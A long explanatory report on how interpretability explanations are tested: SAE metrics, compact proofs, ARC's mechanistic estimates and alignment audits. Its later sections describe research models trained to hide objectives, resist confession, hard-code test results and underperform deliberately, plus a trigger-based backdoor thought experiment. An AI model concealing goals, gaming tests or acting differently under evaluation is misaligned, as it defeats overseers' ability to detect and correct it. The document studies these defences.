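Sutter's team showed that this can happen in practice. They gave random weights to language models from the Pythia family, with sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models cannot complete the sentence about Mary and John, yet the team used a flexible map to match them to an algorithm for the task with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Since the models had learned nothing, the algorithm must have come from the map.

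Two further results suggest how to guard against this. As the model trained, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, and rotations came close to a perfect score only once training had finished. The flexible maps also did badly on test sentences with names that the researchers had not used to fit them. A map that works on new names is therefore much better evidence than one that works only on familiar ones.

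Neither safeguard is complete. Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotations had also learned some of the task. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. Researchers may miss real features if they allow only rotations, and may find spurious ones if they allow more complicated maps.

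### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in a similar way, by inserting its reconstruction in place of the model's real activations and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next word. They often report this as loss recovered, with the loss after setting the activations to zero as the baseline. Suppose the loss is 2 in the original model, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with the activations at zero. Then

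loss recovered = (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%.

A rise in loss from 2 to 3 is serious, even though the score looks excellent. With loss in the usual natural-logarithm units, the model now typically gives the correct next word only about 37% of the probability it gave before. The score is high because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that almost anything is better. If zeroing them had raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would have scored 67%.

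In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed a more informative measure: the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. Loss falls slowly as training uses more computing power, so even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computing power. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and by the usual measure it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

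That loss of performance came from replacing the activations at a single point in the network, about five-sixths of the way through. The missing 1.8% therefore contains much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model. We can't tell from this figure which abilities suffered, and rare ones might have suffered most while hardly affecting the average. The English explanations that Paulo and Belrose inserted into a model scored roughly zero on the same kind of scale.

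Accurate reconstruction would not be enough either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reproduce activations perfectly by giving every possible activation its own entry. Such a dictionary would be useless because it would contain no general features. So researchers also check whether people can describe the features, but a lenient test can be misleading. For example, one feature responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responds to "stop" got a high score because the scoring method gave too little weight to other uses of "stop", for which the feature does not activate.

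In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers. A random network still receives real text, and some of the text's structure survives in its activations. So a feature that people can describe may reflect the text rather than what the network learned to do with it.

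### How strict the tests should be

Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's SAE, thinks the field has hardly begun to pass demanding tests. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he writes that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He does not say exactly which metrics he means. Redwood's scores of 72% and 86% were well above zero, but they were for single behaviours in very small models.

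Gao sees the zeros as a reason for optimism, because they leave plenty of room for measurable progress. His team trains models to have few connections, then tests a circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average over all the training text. This is stricter than Wang's method, which averages over similar sentences and so keeps information about the grammar, but Gao admits that it is still weaker than full causal scrubbing. He also thinks researchers have little incentive to adopt a stricter test, because they will probably publish a less impressive result.

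Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, believes that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and he doubts that anyone will. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after the causal scrubbing results, and he is glad it did. He advises interpretability researchers to judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements, rather than by faithfulness scores.

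## Predicting a network's behaviour without running it

Swapping activations tests an explanation only on the swaps that researchers try. A stricter test requires the explanation to predict a number, such as the network's accuracy, which anyone can compare with the true value. Running the network many times would also give that number, so someone who claims to understand the network should be able to estimate it from the weights with less computation.

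### Shorter proofs from better explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method used to prove the guarantees for the card-shuffling networks. The proofs are calculations on the weights, and a good explanation should make the calculation short and the guaranteed accuracy high.

Gross's team trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models differed only in their random seeds, and each had one attention head and no feedforward layers. On average they were right for 99.92% of sequences. They all worked in the same simple way. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the whole number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Given 12, 40, 7 and 38, it puts about twelve times as much attention on 40 as on 38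 and almost none on the others, so the model outputs 40.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The team's first shortcut works because the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so mixing several small numbers cannot cause an error that none of them would cause alone. For example, if the largest number is 40 and the last is 38, and the network is right both when the other places hold only 12s and when they hold only 7s, it is also right when they hold a 12 and a 7. The team therefore had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

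Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them. The table compares four of the team's 102 proof strategies. Its last column estimates how many separate numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully if the explanation were true.

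| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Try sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Group the small numbers as well | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last two rows differ in how they find the worst case of a sum. Suppose two terms both depend on the largest number in the sequence. A crude proof takes the worst value of each term separately, so it may use 5 as the largest number in one term and 60 in the other. The team knew from its explanation that some terms hardly vary with anything else. It could therefore add the main part of such a term to the other term before finding the worst case, and take the worst case separately only for the small remainder. This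 doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, proofs that assumed attention depends only on a number's size gave the strongest guarantees for the networks where this was closest to true. This supports using the strength of the guarantee to judge the explanation.

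A grade based on a proof is hard to inflate, because the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the values that do the most harm. The parts an explanation leaves out therefore can't raise its grade. Wang's team instead replaced the unexplained parts of GPT-2 with averages, and Redwood replaced them with activations from other inputs.

Assuming the worst also makes the method hard to extend to bigger networks. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which moves a score up or down by 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. Gross's team met this problem even in a network with one layer. When it simplified several matrices separately before multiplying them, the guaranteed error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless. The team suspects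 that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. It also says its proofs gave no really new insight into the networks, and suggests that researchers might settle for reasoning about the typical case.

### Estimates in place of guarantees

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, has taken that route by trying to produce mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a network's average behaviour deduced from its structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit takes three inputs, A, B and C, each true half the time, and computes "(A and B) and (B and C)". Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so a first estimate is that both are true 1/16 of the time. Someone who notices that B appears in both brackets will correct this to 1/8, which is exact.

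The first estimate was a reasonable guess for someone who had found no connection between the brackets, and the explanation consisted of pointing one out. An estimate of this kind is never worthless in the way a proof can be, because there is always some best guess, though the estimate can be wrong.

A mechanistic estimate also differs from a generalisation. Suppose there is no known reason to expect a circuit's average output to differ from 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone who treats these inputs as a sample will conclude that the average is 1. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimator should count only the hundred cases it has checked. If the inputs are strings of 20 bits, its estimate is 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. The sampler has inferred that there is a reason for the 1s without learning what it is, so the inference isn't mechanistic, even though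 ARC's alternative looks perverse. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that the method should not use random sampling.

Sampling is nevertheless ARC's yardstick, because it is so hard to beat. If someone runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well:

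(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / *N*, in about the time that *N* runs would take.

The estimator may use an explanation of the network, as long as it is not much longer than the network itself. As first stated, this rule had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's repair is to give the network an additional input that sets the context, and to require the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list the answer for each one.

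The argument for the principle is that an estimator should treat random structure and real structure differently, and an explanation lets it distinguish them. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have an average output of 0.49 when a simple calculation suggests 0.5. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. If the difference has a cause, such as an input that several parts share, the explanation can include it. If it is an accident, the output may depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 in slightly fewer than half of the 1,024 cases. The explanation can then identify those ten bits so that the estimator can check those cases. Using an explanation to choose which inputs to check should never be worse than sampling them at random.

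That is an unproven intuition, and it has bold consequences. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. One network, with ten parameters, reads two numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two.

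ARC worked out how to write a perfect version by hand, and that version is easier to follow than the trained one. It has two neurons, P and Q, which start at zero. When a number *x* arrives, the network updates them both:

new P = ReLU(*x* − P + Q)

new Q = ReLU(−*x* + P − Q)

The final score for the first position is P − Q, and the final score for the second is Q − P. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5. After the 3, P is 3 and Q is 0. After the 5, P is 5 − 3 = 2 and Q is still 0, because −5 + 3 is negative. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network chooses the first position, which held the 3. For any inputs, the first position's score is the second input minus the first.

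The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights are not all equal in size. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which has no effect on the output, so that the two input weights became 1 and −1. The network then prefers the second position when

*ax*₀ − *bx*₁

is positive and the first when it is negative. Here *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. If we plot *x*₀ against *x*₁, the possible inputs divide into six wedges that meet at zero, each with its own *a* and *b*.

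In four wedges the inputs are far enough apart that ARC only had to check which of *a* and *b* is larger to show that the network is always right. The other two wedges contain the nearly equal pairs, and the network is always right in them only if *a* equals *b*. Training brought *a* and *b* to within about one part in 2,048 of each other. Suppose *a* is 2,048 and *b* is 2,049, and the inputs are 10.001 and 10. Then *ax*₀ − *bx*₁ is about −8, so the network wrongly classifies the first number as smaller.

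This also gives the error rate. The inputs come from a bell curve centred on zero, so a pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the plot. The network is wrong about pairs that fall between the line where the inputs are equal and the line where its answer changes. The slopes of these lines differ by one part in 2,048, which makes an angle of 1/4,096 of a radian. The gap occurs on both sides of the centre, so it covers 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. The share of inputs that cause errors is therefore 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

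### Counting surprise in bits

An explanation full of unexplained coincidences could still give an accurate estimate. ARC therefore also judges explanations by surprise accounting, which counts in bits everything that the explanation leaves unexplained or that requires checking. A result with a one-in-two chance has one bit of surprise, and a result with a one-in-2,048 chance has 11. The total is the surprise of the checks made along the way plus whatever surprise remains in the network's actual accuracy once the estimate is known.

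| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
| Check whether *a* or *b* is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that *a* and *b* agree to one part in 2,048 in the other two | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

Rescaling and deduction cost nothing because they would work in the same way whatever the weights were.

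ARC then compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied. A process that picks the best of about 1,000 candidates supplies ten bits of selection, which can account for ten bits of surprise. ARC calls an understanding full when its total surprise is no more than the selection that produced the network. If the surprise is greater, the explanation includes coincidences that training does not account for, so it is missing a reason for them.

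For the ten-weight network, ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits, since training probably had to make *a* and *b* nearly equal to reach such high accuracy. This estimate is the weakest step in the argument because it is a judgement, not a measurement. The storage size of the weights sets only a loose upper limit, since ten weights at 32 bits each take up 320 bits, eight times that estimate.

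The analysis was also close to brute force, because ARC went through the wedges one by one. The number of these regions can grow exponentially as a network processes more steps. A list of checks on all of them would soon contain more bits than the weights, so it would no longer count as understanding by ARC's standard.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network ARC studied finds the second-largest of three numbers, using four neurons and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC shortened the analysis by treating parts of the network that are nearly mirror images of each other as if they were identical. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the one with ten weights. ARC again wrote a better network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

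With ten numbers to read, 16 neurons and 432 weights, the same kind of network defeated ARC. This one is right 95.3% of the time. Part of it is quite readable. Two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. On the sequence 3, 7, 5 they behave approximately as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Two other neurons use these values to compute what the overall maximum would be without one recent number. This is useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

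ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. With 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, it is larger and more accurate than the trained network. By a loose version of the construction criterion, ARC understands the task very well. But it has matched only a few of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. Five of the trained network's neurons have simple connections, and most of the other 11 are densely connected. The descriptions of the readable neurons are approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. Nobody can use this partial account to derive the trained network's accuracy of 95.3%, or to explain why it is not 90% or 99%.

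ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. It suggests adding noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered copies, so that a lucky guess can't win. One reader found that the network's activations follow a spiral as it reads the sequence, and that the place on the spiral indicates a position. A smaller shift separates the largest number from the second-largest. When asked to turn this into an estimate deduced from the weights, the reader said they were getting close. Nobody appears to have announced a solution by early October 2026, and in June ARC still described the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

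ARC expects that matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough, and that fully understanding the network would be harder still. Language models can easily do the one task this network was trained on. If researchers cannot explain these 432 weights, a complete explanation of a language model is a very long way off.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They set the weights at random, then used each network's particular weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

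If a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU is known to be 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would take about 3,400 draws to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01. In a wide random network, each neuron in the next layer sums many such outputs that are only weakly related, so its input is also close to a bell curve, and the calculation can be repeated layer by layer.

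But the inputs are not exactly bell-shaped, and small errors would build up. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and the covariances between pairs of neurons. Higher-order cumulants describe relations among three or more neurons, or a neuron's own departure from a bell curve, and are zero if everything is exactly bell-shaped. Tracking more orders takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, gives a better estimate.

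Wu's team proved that the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width of the network. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently small errors, and polynomial functions in place of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because the team had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

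The results for rare events matter more for safety. The team changed the last step so that each network's output was the probability of crossing a high threshold. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the typical error was under 30% even for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost certainly miss such an event and give an estimate of zero.

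Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one by improving the estimate directly, without showing the small network any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse once the weights are no longer random.

The main limit of the result is that it applies to random networks, where the relations among many neurons are weak enough to ignore. Training can make a few of these relations very important, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders will miss them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as an inductive step. It hopes to keep a record, updated throughout training, of which relations have become important. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on very wide networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer,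 but it had not solved even that case.

### The estimation contest

In June 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Entrants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate their average outputs within a fixed amount of computation. Any technique is allowed, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

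In the first scored round, however, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One documented entry used the same set of evenly spread input points for every network. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), which describes the entry, reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The score takes computing use into account, and the entry also used a faster way of multiplying matrices. Neither technique requires understanding the particular network.

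This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns what methods exist, not which ones entrants found in a few weeks. The networks, 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, were also a hard case for cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first round, compared with 1/64 in the four-layer experiments where the method did well. The organisers said they wanted to make such methods more competitive in the second round, and chose networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 wide, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. A win for cumulants in that round would confirm that they suit wide, shallow networks, but would be little evidence about how they perform on deep ones.

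The second round closes on 17 October 2026. At the start of October, the organisers were still checking first-round entries and had not announced that round's winners.

### A number that nobody understands

The contest also shows that a good estimate can come with little understanding. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey by a participant, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a published description. ARC seems to have expected this, because it offers separate prizes for the methods that most improve understanding of the problem, which would be unnecessary if the score measured understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give less weight to heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

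Excluding sampling does not solve this. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations in its scheme. It imagines them written in a formal language, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, for only an algorithm to use. *AlgZoo* describes the approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. An estimate could therefore meet the matching sampling principle, and even count as a full understanding under surprise accounting, without anyone learning anything new about how the network works.

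Whether that matters depends on what the number is for. It would be of little use for learning how a language model holds a conversation, but someone who wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic might not need to read the explanation, just as a passenger doesn't need to follow the stress calculations for an aircraft wing. Engineers can test a wing, however, while the estimates ARC most wants are for events too rare to observe.

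One of ARC's own examples shows how an explanation that leaves something out can badly underestimate a risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one in a million chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. If they share a cause that the explanation omits, the chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times larger. A few thousand test runs would probably reveal nothing wrong in either case. A compact proof cannot fail in this way, because it has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. ARC is willing to give up that protection. In the version of its principle meant for trained networks, the estimator need not be able to verify its explanation, and the promised accuracy is an average over the random choices made in training. People would then have to trust a particular estimate because they understood the method that produced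 it, without understanding the network.

### What an average leaves out

Explaining a network's average performance is often less useful than explaining which inputs it gets wrong. The 100 copies of BERT did almost equally well on a standard test but very differently on sentences with their nouns swapped, so even a perfect estimate of the first result would not have helped predict the second. The analysis of the ten-weight network is more informative than the error rate of one in 13,000 that it gives, because it also shows that the errors occur only in near-ties. Another network could have the same error rate but fail whenever the first number is above a certain size, and a user might well accept one of these networks and reject the other.

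ARC's methods can estimate the average of any precisely defined quantity, not only ordinary accuracy. If the quantity is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a catastrophe. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) explains that even tiny probabilities of this kind matter, because a failure that is rare in testing may become common when circumstances change. His example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Training the model to lower a good estimate of the failure's probability could remove the failure before anyone had seen it happen.

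This requires a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. ARC suggests that a group of AI systems could inspect a model's outputs for anything suspicious, but concedes that a smarter model might deceive them. The estimate would then measure how often the group finds an output suspicious, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. ARC hopes to deal with this separately by flagging outputs that look safe for an unusual reason.

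Predicting a network's behaviour without running it also requires a precise description of the inputs. There are formulas for a bell curve and for the possible positions in a board game, but nobody has one for what people will type to a language model. ARC notes that a generative model could replace the formula by turning random numbers into realistic inputs, but the estimator would then have to handle that second network too, and the result would cover only the inputs the generative model tends to produce.

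## What audits can find and what they cannot rule out

Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates work only on networks far smaller than the models companies release. People who must decide whether to release a large model usually consider an understanding of it sufficient if it lets them find, predict or repair whatever matters for the decision. Researchers can test for this kind of understanding by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether other people find it.

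### Asking developers to show that they understand

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed requiring developers to show how well they understand a model, with a standard that rises as models become more capable. He thought ordinary tests were good enough to measure what a model can do. If a model hides an ability, developers can draw it out by training the model on tasks that need it, because every failure raises the loss. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims gives the same answers as one that does share them, so training has nothing to correct. Hubinger's follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), keeps this distinction between testing abilities and testing aims.

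Hubinger proposed that evaluators examine the developers as well as the model. Developers would have to explain what sort of model they have and why training produced it. They could use any method, but the explanation would have to be good enough to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger was not sure that anyone understood any model that well.

He also did not know how developers could prove it. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to an explanation in which every part of the model is important. An auditing game, in which one team hides a fault in a model and another looks for it, measures how well tools work across many models, not how well anyone understands the model awaiting release. Developers could try to predict how the model will behave in new situations, but they could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without learning why either behaves as it does.

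Testers also cannot check the predictions that matter most. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well until a prompt contains those primes. The model could easily check that they multiply to RSA-2048, but testers cannot write the prompt, so they would never see the bad behaviour.

In comments on his own essay, Hubinger suggested two partial substitutes. One is to ask developers to remove a fault by deleting training data and retraining, which would require them to know which examples taught the model to misbehave. Retraining would be too expensive for the largest models. The other is to make developers explain every failure after it happens, which helps only if people can recover from the early failures. This test may also be too easy, since a failure such as Llama's confusion over 9.11 is much easier to explain than to predict.

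### Locate, repair, certify

Neel Somani, who works on translating parts of transformers into formally verified programs, has proposed that networks should be debuggable, a standard closer to ordinary software engineering. This involves three demands, each harder than the last, which Llama's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 can illustrate.

1. Locate the fault. Transluce's researchers traced the mistake to activations for dates and Bible verses. Somani would also want a search for counterexamples, such as questions that Llama gets wrong while those activations are low.
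2. Repair it predictably. Suppressing the activations corrected the answer. The repair should also leave Llama's other behaviour unchanged on a stated set of inputs.
3. Certify the repair. Someone has to show that the mistake cannot occur on any input in that set.

A set with one wording of the question and every pair of numbers from 0.00 to 99.99 has 100 million members, and a computer could try them all. Allowing any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 before the question makes the set 10²⁰ times larger, and only a proof could cover it.

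Somani compares this with a web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely. He thinks it is hopeless to try to prove that a language model will never produce harmful output. Certification can therefore establish that a fault is absent, but only within a set of inputs that someone can define exactly, and nobody can define the prompts people type to a chatbot that way. Even within an exactly defined set, automatic provers have difficulty with the standard form of attention, and nobody has met the third demand for a large language model.

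### The hidden objective

The best-known auditing game tested only whether people could find a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to give answers that reward models would overrate, whether or not users wanted them. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training according to how much people are likely to approve of them. The researchers trained the language model on documents about supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

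Four teams who did not know about the objective then looked for anything wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose problems. The fourth team could only send the model text and did not find it.

This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may seem. The successful teams had the documents describing the quirks, so they could learn a lot about the objective without looking inside the network. The game also can't be repeated with the same people, because they now know the answer.

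Anthropic therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one agent that used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. A single agent won only 13% of its games under realistic conditions and tended to get stuck on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

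Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### AuditBench

A tool that works in one game may not work in others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools across 56 purpose-built models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that display it. It then trained every model not to confess, using examples of evasive answers and, for some models, penalties for confessing too.

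An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective addition was a helper model that wrote many unfinished texts for the target to continue outside the chat format, which raised the rate to 58.0%. The next two best tools also generated varied prompts, and none of the three uses the target's internals.

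The table compares chat alone with the average for five tools that use a model's internals.

| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples only | Success stays at about 34% |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | Success falls by 3.5 percentage points |
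| Conversations | Examples and penalties | Success falls by 3.8 percentage points |

Internal tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. With the hardest models, in the last row, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Marks's team used documents to plant its model's objective, so its success may be weak evidence that audits can find faults a model acquires in other ways.

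One internal tool lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. It steered models towards honesty by adding a direction to their activations. This often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent wasted effort investigating.

SAEs helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16. Another behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

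In that case the evidence was available, but the agent failed to interpret it. A human expert or a stronger agent might get more from the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents will depend less on how a tool presents its results. AuditBench therefore measures what one fairly small model could find with these tools, which may be much less than the activations could reveal.

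In another game, run in 2025 by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only the models' answers could not identify which models deliberately underperformed on tests, as Sheshadri and colleagues note.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because training a finished model on one narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations, while a fault that develops throughout training may be more spread out.

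### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

In 2025, researchers tested whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at practical tasks other than auditing. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and might, for example, class a prompt as harmful if the sum is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. An SAE ought to help when examples are scarce, because its features are supposed to be meaningful concepts already, so the probe only has to pick a few of them.

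*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes add anything to standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page. For each task, the team chose the best of five standard methods on one set of data and measured its performance on another. The team then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates to see whether average performance improved.

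With plenty of data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly, because the method that does best on the first set of data is not always the best on new data. SAEs also did not help when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. On mislabelled data, the team compared a single SAE probe directly with a standard one and again found no advantage. When the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, the SAE probe often did worse.

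The readable features were modestly useful. One probe detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and one of its eight features was about materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers used the feature descriptions to keep only the most relevant feature, the probe handled a change of language slightly better. However, simpler methods could provide many of the insights the team got from SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), the researchers recall being repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a stronger baseline.

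In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes did better than SAEs and took little compute. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

One researcher objected to the probing tests, arguing that there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with classification. The tests also differ from an audit because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, as it did for the models that opposed AI regulation. The tests are therefore good evidence against using SAEs to detect known problems, but weaker evidence against using them to discover unknown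 ones.

SAEs have done better on some other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a case in which labelled data was scarce and removing SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. On the benchmark AxBench, simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, but a later paper replied that SAEs can outperform them. Such disputes are partly about what counts as a fair baseline. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) makes the broader claim that anything people want to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it.

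### Audits of released models

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the strongest counterexample to that claim, because researchers subtracted the direction associated with being under evaluation, which they could not have done just by talking to the model. Even here, Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex techniques. He told 80,000 Hours that he had also become "a big convert to probes".

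Other findings in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, came from watching behaviour. The card for Claude 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" state that two copies of Claude Opus 4 very often reach in long conversations with each other. Anthropic found it with the help of an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once. The same agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, though a person had to review the conversations.

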